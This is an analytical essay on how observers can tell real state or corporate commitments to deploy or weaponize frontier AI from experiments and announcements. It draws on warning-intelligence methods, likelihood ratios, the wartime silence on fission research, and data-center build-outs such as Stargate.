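# How to tell a real move to deploy or weaponize frontier AI from experiments and announcements

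## What separates preparation from exercise, and what counts as a threshold in AI

Warning intelligence is the branch of intelligence work that tries to judge whether a state is preparing to attack. Its analysts watch for indicators, which are observable steps an actor would be expected to take if a given hypothesis about its plans were true. American and British agencies began to work this way in the late 1940s, when they started to bring together scattered evidence of Soviet and Chinese intentions. Frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time, now raises a similar problem. A state or company may be testing such a model, showing it off, announcing plans for it or committing itself to use it, but an outsider sees much the same chips, contracts, hiring and statements in each case.

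In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) apply warning methods to AI systems that slip out of their operators' control. They follow intelligence practice in using "indicator" for what an observer might see and "indication" for what someone has documented. Deployment and weaponization, by contrast, depend on decisions that people make, often in private. Military analysts have long experience of inferring such decisions from outside.

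### Steps that an exercise leaves out

An army on exercise moves troops, convenes staffs and generates radio traffic, and so does an army about to attack. In the summer of 1968, the Soviet Union announced a series of exercises in and around Czechoslovakia, and even gave a scenario for one of them, while it assembled the force that invaded on the night of 20 August. Cynthia Grabo, an analyst at the US National Indications Center, examined the case in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1972), a secret manual that the US government released in 2002. She records that Soviet forces held no real exercise all summer and that the deployments wrecked their training program, yet much intelligence reporting repeated the Soviet announcements as fact.

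Analysts who expected an invasion relied most on evidence about supplies. The twenty or more divisions around Czechoslovakia could still be explained, with some strain, as pressure on the government in Prague. Grabo thought only an invasion could explain the supply effort. Before 1 August, eyewitnesses reported Soviet troops emptying ammunition dumps in Eastern Europe. At one divisional store in East Germany, the guards had left the watchtowers, which she believed had not happened since the Second World War. The army also took trucks and drivers from civilian work at the height of the harvest.

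Grabo claims that the supply build-up is always greater for combat than for an exercise. The gap may be widest in medicine. Units on maneuvers have few wounded, while units about to fight need field hospitals, extra doctors, different drugs and a great deal of blood, so a sudden blood drive or call-up of physicians deserves attention. Indicator lists also include both a surge in training and a sudden halt to it, which puzzles newcomers. A surge may come months or years before a war and may reflect only a wish to be ready. A halt comes when commanders call units back from the ranges because they may need them, so Grabo distrusted the reassuring remark that things looked quiet.

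Each of these steps imposes a loss on somebody, and an exercise planner has no reason to give up part of a harvest. Some steps also expire. Donated blood keeps for weeks, and the Soviet reservists called up in May 1968 could legally serve for only three months. When the limit ran out in early August, some of them reportedly went on hunger strike, and in at least one unit the army sent them home and called up a fresh group four days before the invasion. An actor that takes such a step must act before it expires or repeat it and bear the losses again. Other steps are hard to reverse. North Korea moved civilians away from the 38th parallel in March 1950, three months before it attacked the South. A government that evacuates its own border villages cannot undo the disruption by cancelling the plan.

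A step of this kind is called a discriminating indicator, or discriminator, because it is much more likely to appear before an attack than before an exercise. It does not show when an attack will come. US analysts judged the Soviet force ready around 1 August 1968, then relaxed when the first days of the month passed quietly, although supplies were still moving. Analysts can also underrate a good discriminator. In early November 1950, China ordered thousands of maps of Korea for its troops in Manchuria, but analysts gave the order too little weight in judging whether China would enter the war.

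Nearly all of Grabo's cases ended in an attack or a confrontation, and she chose them knowing how they ended. They are a fair guide to what real preparations include, but an analyst who wants to use a sign to tell preparation from exercise needs to know how often it appears in both. For exercises, Grabo relied on analysts' familiarity with normal activity and gave no counts, which weakens her cases as evidence.

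### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio makes that dependence explicit. It is the probability of seeing a piece of evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false:

LR = P(evidence | hypothesis true) ÷ P(evidence | hypothesis false)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a step occurs in 80% of real preparations and 20% of exercises. Its likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4. A second step that occurs in 90% of real preparations and 85% of exercises has a ratio of about 1.06. The second step occurs in more real preparations than the first, but it is almost useless as a warning because it occurs nearly as often in exercises.

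An analyst uses the ratio by multiplying it by the odds she held before the evidence came in. If she gave an attack a 10% chance, her odds were 1 to 9. A ratio of 4 changes them to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. A ratio of 1.06 raises the probability from 10% to only about 10.5%. She can safely multiply several ratios together only if the steps do not depend on one another. Grabo did not use this arithmetic, but she remarked that steps with no defensive or precautionary explanation would score very high for anyone who did.

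The absence of a step is also evidence. The 80% step is missing from 20% of real preparations and 80% of exercises, so its absence has a ratio of 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25 and lowers the analyst's estimate from 10% to under 3%. The absence of the near-universal step has a ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.15, or 0.67, and lowers her estimate from 10% to about 7%. She therefore learns more from not finding a near-universal step than from finding it.

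This assumes that she would have seen the step if it had happened. If her sources catch it only half the time, she will observe it in 40% of real preparations and 10% of exercises. The ratio for a sighting is still 4, but the ratio for seeing nothing weakens from 0.25 to 0.67, because her sources may have missed the step. Seeing nothing is therefore weaker evidence against a real preparation in a closed place than in a well-watched one.

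With frontier AI, there is seldom only one alternative to commitment, which complicates the ratio's denominator. For example, 80% of actors committed to deploying a model might rent a large block of compute (the chips and processing used to train or run AI models), compared with 70% of actors who are only experimenting and 10% of those who have only made an announcement. The ratio is then 8 when commitment is compared with an empty announcement, about 1.1 when it is compared with an experiment, and 2 overall if the two alternatives are equally likely. An analyst who asks only whether the step is consistent with deployment will miss this difference. Nobody has the counts to calculate these figures for frontier AI, where cases are few and recent, so the ratio can guide reasoning here but can't provide a measured result.

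### Signals, by-products and what a cost can prove

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a statement or action that an actor uses to convey a message on purpose, such as a threat, a pledge or a release date. An index is behavior that observers believe is tied to the actor's real abilities or intentions, whatever the actor wants them to believe. By-products of preparation, such as the missing trucks and the empty ammunition dump, are indices. Part of their value is that an actor would often rather hide them. But an actor that learns which by-products its rivals watch can suppress or stage them.

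Armies routinely suppress signs of their preparations. *OPSEC Indicators*, a US joint doctrine text on operations security, warns that an adversary will compare a repeated indicator with the normal profile of activity and add it to the profile of an operation, even without understanding its purpose. An indicator that appears only once and briefly is hard to detect and evaluate. An observer therefore needs a baseline of normal activity, but in frontier AI that baseline keeps changing, and a chip purchase that would have been startling a few years ago may now be ordinary.

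A costly signal is an action meant to convey intent, and it is believable because an insincere actor would be unwilling to bear its cost. Yoder (2026) adds in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that this cost must fall on a dishonest sender but need not fall on an honest one. Honest senders are then more likely than pretenders to take the action, and the likelihood ratio compares these two probabilities.

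A brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applies four kinds of costly signal to AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) traces these four kinds to 2021 work by the political scientist Kai Quek.

- Tying hands means making a commitment that costs something only if the actor later goes back on it. A public pledge to test and evaluate models is an AI example.
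- Sunk costs are built in from the start, whatever the actor does next. CSET's examples include large investments in testing facilities, and licensing and registration requirements for algorithms.
- Installment costs fall due in the future. An actor that accepts lasting verification of its AI systems, or an accounting of how its data centers use their chips, goes on paying for as long as the arrangement runs.
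- Reducible costs come up front, but the actor can earn some of them back depending on what it does afterwards. Investment in interpretable models, whose inner workings people can follow, is of this kind.

Most of these examples concern good conduct, but the same categories help in judging whether an actor is committing to deploy or weaponize AI. A new data center is weak evidence of a particular military plan because an owner that drops the plan can rent the machines to somebody else, which makes much of the apparent sunk cost reducible. A permanent operating staff is an installment cost and is harder to keep up for show, since a bluffer can afford one impressive demonstration more easily than five years of salaries. The size of a cost also depends on who bears it. CSET cautions that companies may assess costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

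How an actor would want to mislead others depends on its goals. In Yoder's account, states bargaining over a dispute have reason to exaggerate how far they will go, while states trying to calm a rival have reason to play down any hostile aims. Applied to AI, the first motive leads to spoofing, which means showing an indicator without the commitment it is supposed to reveal. A state that fears countermeasures has the opposite motive and turns to concealment, making the commitment while hiding or disguising its indicators. The same government may do both, toward different audiences or on different issues.

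Yoder also argues that reassurance is the harder task. A state that is willing to fight can often find signals that do it little harm but would badly harm a bluffer, whereas a peaceful state's cooperative gestures tend to leave it exposed, so even sincere states hesitate to make them. Patell and Guest think AI makes reassurance especially difficult. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise made today may not hold once AI has made the country far stronger (the "power shift problem"), and the people in charge or their aims may also change (the "type shift problem"). These arguments are theoretical and not based on past cases. Still, they give a reason to treat evidence of restraint as bearing only on what an actor intends now, under present limits on its power.

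### What counts as a threshold

People who warn of war may not agree on what they are warning about. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, a US Army War College publication, describes a meeting at which military planners tried to define "unambiguous warning" of war. After more than 90 minutes they were no closer to a common definition, and their views had hardened and moved apart. The equivalent in AI of an army crossing a border may be harder to see, because it may be a budget decision or a change in who has access to a model.

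Here, an actor crosses a threshold when it commits to deploying or weaponizing a capability. In AI developers' safety policies, a capability threshold is instead a level of ability that calls for stronger protection. A model can reach that level without anyone having decided to use it. Five hypotheses about an actor need to be kept separate.

| Hypothesis | What the actor is doing | What it has to pay for |
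|---|---|---|
| Experimenting | Finding out what a model can do, while free to drop it | Trial runs, small contracts, some staff time |
| Posturing | Trying to make others believe in an ability or a resolve that it may not have | Whatever the audience can see |
| Announcing | Stating a plan that it has not yet begun to carry out | A statement, and some reputation if nothing follows |
| Committing to deploy | Putting a capability into regular use and arranging to keep it there | Running capacity, support staff, security, changes to existing work |
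| Committing to weaponize | Preparing a capability for operational use against an adversary | Running capacity and support, links to military networks or hardware, trained units, authority to use it |

Deployment need not be public, so a developer that runs an unreleased model throughout its own research has deployed it. Military use need not be weaponization either. A model that drafts supply memos for an army is deployed but not weaponized. It becomes a weapon, or part of one, when the army connects it to its targeting or readies it for breaking into another state's networks. Planning aids fall in between, and a fair test is whether commanders would act against an adversary based on the output. The hypotheses can also overlap, since a company may announce a product it is fully committed to, and a ministry may posture about a program that is still an experiment.

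Who makes the commitment also matters. Patell and Guest observe that in the United States, companies seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build very powerful AI, while the military would use it against another state. Governments can buy what companies build, and in 2025 US defense officials made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling permits spending without requiring it, so the figure alone is consistent with either an experiment or a commitment. Foreign observers may not distinguish between company and state. After DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

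### One model, one data center, two kinds of user

Unlike tanks, general-purpose models have many civilian uses. Hickey (2024), writing from OpenAI in *The GPT Dilemma*, traces this dual-use problem through four points in a model's life. The first is its inputs, which are data, algorithms and compute. The machines that run a climate model can also run simulations for war planning. The second is the trained model's capabilities, since a model that helps with medical diagnosis could also assist with battlefield triage. The third is the products that developers build on the model. A system tuned for commercial logistics, for example, can also manage military supplies. The fourth is deployment, where much depends on who has access and on what terms.

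Hickey uses the term "distinguishability", borrowed from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, for how easily other states can tell civilian from military use. He thinks it is generally low for these models and that compute is the most promising input to examine. He also says that turning a civilian model into a military one can require research on the specific application, military hardware, testing under military conditions and integration with existing defense systems. The longer that takes, the easier it is for others to tell the two uses apart.

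An observer looking for weaponization should expect to learn little from the early stages, which civilian and military projects share, and more from the conversion work, which a purely civilian actor doesn't need to do. Hickey gives reasons to expect conversion work to become less revealing, since more general models need less adaptation for each new purpose. His paper is conceptual and does not measure the resources any conversion has required. Cases will have to show how much adaptation a military force still needs before it can rely on a frontier model.

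Grabo faced a milder version of the problem with roads, depots and airfields, which serve an economy as well as an army. She asked how urgently a state was building, whether the project had a civilian use, whether it exceeded any visible need, how permanent it was, and what else was going on at the time. The last question is the most useful one for data centers. Civilian use is nearly always plausible for them, and excess is hard to judge when companies expect demand to keep growing. Urgency is still visible, but competition for customers explains it as well as a military deadline does. The permanence test is misleading. Grabo took permanent barracks as a sign that troops were settling in rather than about to attack, but a permanent data center can switch to military work without any new construction.

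### Three questions for every case

An observer can ask three questions about any step, and each bears on a particular part of the likelihood ratio. The step from the earlier example, which appears in 80% of real commitments and 20% of other cases, illustrates this.

An analyst can ask what innocent explanation fits the step, where "innocent" means only that the actor has not made the commitment in question. For example, a company may lock down its offices to protect trade secrets from a competitor. If ordinary business leads 60% of uncommitted actors to take the step, committed actors are only about 1.3 times as likely as uncommitted ones to take it, rather than 4 times.

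An analyst can ask how much money and effort it would take to fake the step. A press release takes almost none. The estimate should cover everything the audience will check, because a bluffer has much less to fake when observers are inattentive. Suppose ordinary business still accounts for the step in 20% of uncommitted cases, but a quarter of the remaining uncommitted actors stage it. The step then appears in 40% of uncommitted cases, and the ratio falls to 2.

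She can also ask what an actor would have to give up to hide the step. If committed actors manage to hide it three times in four, observers see it in 20% of real commitments, the same rate as among the uncommitted, and the ratio drops to 1. If they hide it even more often, seeing the step would count slightly against commitment. Hiding it may mean using remote sites, recruiting from a smaller pool, working more slowly and losing outside customers. These changes may leave new by-products behind.

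## Secrecy: the wartime silence on nuclear fission and the closing of AI research

In early 1939, physicists studying uranium fission were publishing their results within weeks, but by mid-1940 they were withholding nearly everything important. The United States went on to build the bomb that some of them feared, and historians have since read the letters and government files. We can therefore check how well an outsider would have judged by treating the silence as a sign of a weapons program. The threshold here is a commitment to weaponize, meaning a government's decision to pursue a bomb.

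### How fission papers stopped appearing

In fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. If each split releases enough new neutrons to split further nuclei, a chain reaction follows and may cause an explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. The historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard persuaded the British government to keep one of his patents secret in the mid-1930s, although leading British physicists thought his scheme unworkable. The physicists were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

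Szilard was in New York when news of the discovery of fission arrived in January 1939. Soon after, he learned of a telegram from Paris to a physicist at Columbia University, saying that Frédéric Joliot's experiments were secret. He took it to mean that Joliot was working on fission and guarding his results until he could publish them, as scientists had done for centuries. Joliot was starting work on fission, but it is unclear what the telegram referred to, so Szilard may have drawn a correct conclusion from an unrelated message.

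In March, Szilard and Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia confirmed that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and several other refugees then proposed that laboratories outside the dictatorships send their papers to journals, to fix the date of each discovery, but delay printing. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists agreed, and the Columbia group held back its papers while it waited for Joliot to reply.

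Joliot refused. His team doubted that everyone would keep to the pact and feared losing priority and funding for work on nuclear power. They expected the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* records that German scholars met a week later to set up the Uranium Club, a committee to coordinate fission research.

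After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission and on anything else of possible military interest. Scientists in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were neutral, kept publishing. In February 1940, Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to hold his paper on reactor design, and in April he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but a senior colleague eventually took Szilard's side. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium.

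The US government left secrecy to the scientists. When its uranium committee met on 27 April 1940, an admiral suggested that they censor themselves. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of Turner's process without recognizing its connection to fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had started writing to journal editors on behalf of a National Research Council committee, asking them to send him papers on fission before publication. Within a few weeks his group controlled what American journals printed on the subject. It let innocuous papers through and withheld the rest, which Breit expected to publish later with their original dates.

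### What Flerov inferred, and how well

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, without a neutron to set it off. Flerov knew how often papers on fission normally appeared, and when he searched the foreign journals in 1942, he found that they had stopped appearing. According to the Linda Hall Library, he concluded that both the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must be working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program.

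The historian David Holloway gives the dates of the wartime decisions in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Comparing those dates with Weart's account of the journals shows how well silence about fission matched commitment to a bomb in four countries.

| Country | Why fission papers stopped | What the government decided during the war |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Physicists censored themselves from June 1940 | Roosevelt gave the go-ahead to explore a bomb in October 1941 |
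| Britain | Scientists withheld military research from September 1939 | Chose in late summer 1941 to build a bomb |
| Germany | Scientists withheld military research from September 1939 | Essentially chose not to build a bomb |
| Soviet Union | The German invasion of June 1941 halted most nuclear research | Stalin ordered a project on 28 September 1942 |

Flerov was right about Britain and the United States. But the American silence began more than a year before Roosevelt's go-ahead, so anyone who drew the same conclusion in the summer of 1940 would have mistaken the fears of a few physicists for a government plan. He was half right about Germany, which had a research effort but no commitment to a bomb. In 1941 two of his fellow Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated that a bomb would need a critical mass of only 10 kilograms, but the war kept their paper from being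 published. A foreigner who noticed the gap in Soviet journals could have wrongly inferred that the country had a secret program.

The war also shrank scientific journals in general. A wartime item in TIME reported that two national scientific bodies had openly announced "voluntary censorship" of all US scientific publications. The *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because it lacked new research that was not secret. To distinguish the effect of a bomb project from the general effect of the war, an analyst would have had to show that fission papers had declined more steeply than other physics papers.

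Moscow had better evidence than Flerov's. Holloway says the MAUD report, in which a British scientific committee judged a bomb feasible, reached Moscow through a Soviet agent in October 1941. Nobody acted on it. German troops were advancing on the capital, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the British material was a trap. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a review, says Beria first drew Stalin's attention to the Anglo-American plans in early 1942. News of German work then came from another source. Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations helped start the British project, reviewed Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books in 1995 and thought it unclear whether Flerov's letter alone would have made a difference. In principle, the letter could have eased Beria's suspicion, because Britain could forge a report far more easily than it could keep fission research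 out of several countries' journals.

Published papers had already led a Soviet scientist to make a similar proposal. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) called for work on military uses of atomic energy, basing its case mainly on foreign research. Zeldovich and Khariton also relied on a published paper by Peierls.

It is harder to say whether German scientists read the silence as Flerov did. Weart traces the start of their program to Joliot's published results. Werner Heisenberg, a leading figure in the German project, was interned in England when he heard the news of Hiroshima in 1945, and he at first doubted that the bomb was atomic. His surprise suggests that he had not expected an American project to succeed, but it does not prove that no German had suspected one. The secrecy that alerted Flerov did hurt the Germans, because it kept a valuable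 American finding about carbon from them. They measured carbon for themselves later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of.

### How AI developers disclose less

Physicists published almost everything before the war, so their silence stood out. AI developers have become secretive more gradually, and companies in the field already kept many secrets. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety. Three years earlier, it had published GPT-3's size and the mix of data used to train it. OpenAI was selling access to GPT-4, so outsiders could learn nothing more about its commitment to deploy from the omissions.

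The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" research in generative AI. The current and former researchers who spoke to the newspaper mostly said the company was protecting its lead over competitors. Such a delay also makes it harder for outsiders to date a real change, because they have to wait half a year to learn whether a paper has been delayed or will never be published.

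Leading Chinese developers were still releasing model weights in 2026. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines. SiliconANGLE reported in September that Xiaomi had released its MiMo-V2.6 series as open source, and Xiaomi compared its top model with two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. In the United States, The Next Web reported in October that OpenAI had published 722 mathematics papers written by a model it had not released, so a developer can evidently publish much of a model's work while keeping the model private.

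A company's decision to release or withhold its weights is weak evidence about military plans. An army can download open weights like anybody else, and the developer may keep a stronger model for itself. If a Chinese company stopped releasing weights, it might have come under state control, or it might just want customers to pay.

Silence about AI research is weak evidence of a military project, mainly because companies also keep trade secrets. If purely commercial developers withhold their training methods nearly as often as developers committed to a military project, the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. The ratio would have been much higher in physics in 1938, when hardly anyone kept results back for long.

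### Watching Chinese research

CSET has tried to make this kind of observation routine. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) describe a prototype "watchboard" for Chinese work on general AI, by which they mean broadly capable software that functions on its own in unfamiliar situations. Its core is a database of scientists and organizations, which analysts can use to map who works and publishes with whom. Analysts also periodically search the database, a large body of Chinese and English scholarly literature, and the internet, including news feeds, for a set list of keywords in both languages. Each match produces an alert for a person to examine. The designers estimated that a modest working version would need a staff of eleven.

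Their first list of indicators includes new buildings, concentrations of compute, movements of known researchers, suspicious procurement and "black" AI programs. It also includes the "disappearance" of significant researchers or lines of research, which is what Flerov noticed. The list gives no base rates, so an analyst who finds a disappearance cannot tell from it how often disappearances have ordinary causes.

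One such disappearance turned out to be harmless. Xiamen University ran an "artificial brain" project from 2008 to 2011, and a 2017 survey of general AI programs dropped the university from its inventory. When the CSET team searched again in 2021, it found a revived AI institute and 93 papers written jointly with the technology company Tencent. Publications on general AI had dipped only briefly after the original project ended. The team found no major hidden program, and an analyst who had taken the project's end as a sign of secrecy would have been wrong.

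The team missed a development in Wuhan that nobody was hiding. Wuhan University's School of Information Management ranked first in China for AI papers in 2015 and second in 2020, according to a count from CNKI, a large database of Chinese journals. The team had also set aside two grants to Wuhan researchers as outliers. They were worth $10.2 million and $2.8 million, when the average grant in the field was under $120,000. The team recognized the pattern only in 2021, after the city opened an AI computing center and a state institute announced a general AI project that would use it. If analysts can overlook a place that publishes more than a thousand papers a year, they could also fail to notice if it stopped publishing, because they would not have been counting its papers.

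Without publications, the watchboard would lose the co-authorship and citation links that connect researchers. It would also miss young scientists who had never published and so had never entered the database. Keyword alerts only detect words that appear, so someone would have to compare current counts with past ones to find a gap. Analysts could still track buildings, computing centers, tenders and news reports, but these reveal more about the size of an effort than about its content. In a 2023 CSET follow-up, Hannas, Chang, Riesenhuber and Chou acknowledged that nations typically do not share strategic research.

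### Changes that would discriminate better

The 2023 follow-up covers 850 Chinese papers related to general AI, nearly all from 2018 to 2022, and about 1,760 Chinese authors. Only 245 of them appeared on two or more papers, and only 32 on five or more. For most individuals, a year without a paper in the sample is therefore normal and isn't evidence of secrecy.

A year without papers is more informative for a group than for one author because it is less likely to happen by chance. If papers appear independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of a year with none is e^(−λ). An author with five papers in five years has a 37% chance of a blank year. Peking University had 153 papers in the sample, or about 31 a year, so its chance is effectively zero. Papers do not in fact appear independently, since grants end, teams leave for companies and institutes change their names. The true chance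 for a large group is therefore higher than the model gives, but still far lower than for one person.

The silence of a whole subfield or named group is better evidence if its members keep their jobs and budgets while neighboring fields continue to publish. Even then, an analyst has to rule out other causes. China's travel curbs on AI specialists could by themselves reduce the number of conference papers, and a foreign reader who loses access to a journal database will see a gap that Chinese readers don't.

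Withdrawals after submission are more informative than papers that never appear. A company protecting a trade secret would normally stop a paper before submission, but Szilard pulled back papers that journals already had. Authors also withdraw papers when they find mistakes, so the pattern to look for is several unexplained withdrawals from one field within a few weeks.

A classification order is even stronger evidence, because only a state can issue one, so ordinary trade secrecy cannot explain it. It shows that officials consider the subject sensitive, but not that they have decided to build anything, as Szilard's secret patent illustrates.

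### Staged silence and routine papers

Silence is easy to fake at first, because a ministry or company only has to tell some of its staff to stop publishing. It gets harder to keep up over time, because researchers lose credit for their work and may leave. Szilard saw this problem when he suggested paying young physicists extra for the papers they gave up. The bluff also works only on people who count papers, and few do. A boast would reach more people. A developer that restricts access to a finished model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, at least lets outsiders know that the model exists.

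False alarms are thus more likely to come from ordinary secrecy than from deliberate spoofing. CSET warned in 2023 that hiding research can lead rivals to make false assumptions and then enter a cycle of countermeasures. Its example was the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles.

The more serious weakness of this indicator is that an organization can hide its silence on one subject by continuing to publish on others. Breit's group let innocuous papers through, and if it had let through more, Flerov might have found fewer papers than usual instead of none. A large AI laboratory could easily do the same. The CSET team discarded thousands of papers on routine applications such as self-driving cars when it assembled its set of 850. An organization that publishes that much could withhold a dozen papers on one training method, and its total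 would barely change.

Outsiders could not criticize the hidden work, and somebody would have to check every paper for accidental disclosures. That is difficult. McMillan and Abelson's letter disclosed a step toward plutonium because they did not realize it was sensitive. To prevent such slips, a laboratory has to tell more of its researchers what to leave out, which also gives more people the knowledge to leak it.

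## Compute: announced projects, built data centers and hidden sites

Compute is harder to hide than a research result, which a laboratory can keep to itself unnoticed. Training or serving a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips. These turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment at a large site is usually big enough to see in satellite images. Compute is also easy to misread, because companies announce data centers years before they run them, and people often quote planned figures as if the sites were already built. The threshold for a real move here is a commitment to deploy.

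### From a headline to running chips

In January 2025, OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced Stargate at the White House, a plan to build data centers across the United States. RCR Wireless News' *Oracle, OpenAI add 4.5 GW of Stargate AI capacity* puts the headline pledge at $500 billion and 10 gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), and the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

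Construction started more than seven months before the White House announcement. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a directory entry from a non-profit institute that tracks AI data centers, reports that crews were clearing land at the first site in Abilene, Texas, by the end of May 2024. The site's developer, Crusoe, ordered ten gas turbines for it that December. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that the Stargate joint venture itself had apparently signed no contracts, although Oracle and OpenAI were already building in Abilene without SoftBank. This suggests that the announced $500 billion was not yet committed.

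Later announcements added to the confusion. OpenAI said that another 4.5 GW from Oracle would bring Stargate to more than 5 GW "under development", which R&D World distinguished from "operational". In September 2025 the partners named five more sites and put the total at 7 GW of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) reported that the partners said Abilene was operational and could deliver 5.5 GW. Epoch AI expects the whole Abilene site to reach about 1.2 GW and estimates that only one of its eight buildings was running at the time. The 5.5 GW figure probably combines several sites that Oracle had agreed to supply.

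By April 2026 there was some activity at all seven US sites, with more than 9 GW planned, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found only Abilene in operation. The report first put Abilene at 0.6 GW. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 MW was running there, and Epoch AI cut its estimate to about 0.3 GW, including cooling and other overheads, according to its *Changelog*. By then, Abilene's third and fourth buildings had looked complete from above for a month.

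On 10 September 2026, Oracle said it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings to its customer, with 618 MW of IT power, the electricity available to the computing hardware alone. Epoch AI estimates 824 MW of IT power for 1 November, or roughly 1.2 GW with cooling, but this includes the last two buildings on the assumption that they took as long to finish as an earlier one. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* listed no power online at the second Texas site in July, and its *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still listed the New Mexico site as under construction in September. Stargate's US sites were therefore running at no more than 8 to 12% of the 10 GW pledge, depending on whether the pledge counts cooling. In August, OpenAI leased a single campus from SoftBank's SB Energy with a planned capacity of 10 GW, equal to the whole original pledge, according to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases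 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*.

| Step | Where Stargate stood | How it can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | $500 billion and 10 GW, January 2025 | The partners can revise it and lose only some credibility |
| Financing | More than $400 billion planned over three years, September 2025 | Investors can hold back money they have not yet paid |
| Binding contract | A lease on a 10 GW campus, August 2026 | The parties can renegotiate, or leave on the terms they agreed |
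| Power connection | On-site gas and grid power at Abilene | Another tenant can use the same supply |
| Construction | Some activity at all seven US sites, April 2026 | The owner can pause work or find a new tenant |
| Chips installed | 618 MW at Abilene, September 2026 | The chips' owner can rent them to somebody else |
| Chips running | Up to 824 MW of capacity at Abilene, November 2026 | The user can switch to other work with no outward change |

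OpenAI has already reversed one of these steps. It planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, then dropped the expansion and said it would put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. Satellite images of the land would have shown building work before and after the switch, but not that the future user had changed.

Power problems have held the project back more than construction has. Cleanview, which tracks such projects, relays reports in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* that Abilene went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of trouble with power and cooling equipment. In March 2026, New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have carried gas to the site there. Building a private power plant is also expensive. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of a data center with its own gas plant at $19.2 billion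 per gigawatt, excluding chips, compared with the usual $9 to 11 billion without one. An actor that pays the difference is evidently in a hurry, which is evidence that the project is real, though the hurry may be purely commercial.

A large announcement also doesn't show which developer has the most compute in operation. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Abilene third in November. A data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, came first with 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, came second with 946 MW.

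### What a long-term reservation commits the buyer to

Much of this compute is rented. A reservation commits the buyer to pay for a set amount of capacity for a set period, but usually not to run any particular model. Under a "take-or-pay" clause, the buyer owes the money even if the chips sit idle. The commitment is weaker if the buyer may sublet the capacity or leave on short notice.

SpaceX's leases show why the notice period matters. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, an older Memphis site with more than 220,000 chips, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion in all. Google has agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips from October 2026 to June 2029, a total of nearly $29.5 billion. Heffernan writes in *SpaceX*, an article on an investor website, that either side can end "it" on 90 days' notice after an initial ramp-up, but it is unclear which lease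 this means. If it is Google's, then after the ramp-up Google is committed at any time to about three more months of rent, or $2.8 billion, which is less than a tenth of the lease's total value.

Signing such a lease is therefore weaker evidence than paying the rent. In Patell and Guest's terms, the rent is an installment cost, and a buyer who has paid it for two years has given up far more than one who has just signed. But the payments don't show what the capacity is for, since the rent is the same whether the company is training models, serving customers or keeping capacity away from a competitor.

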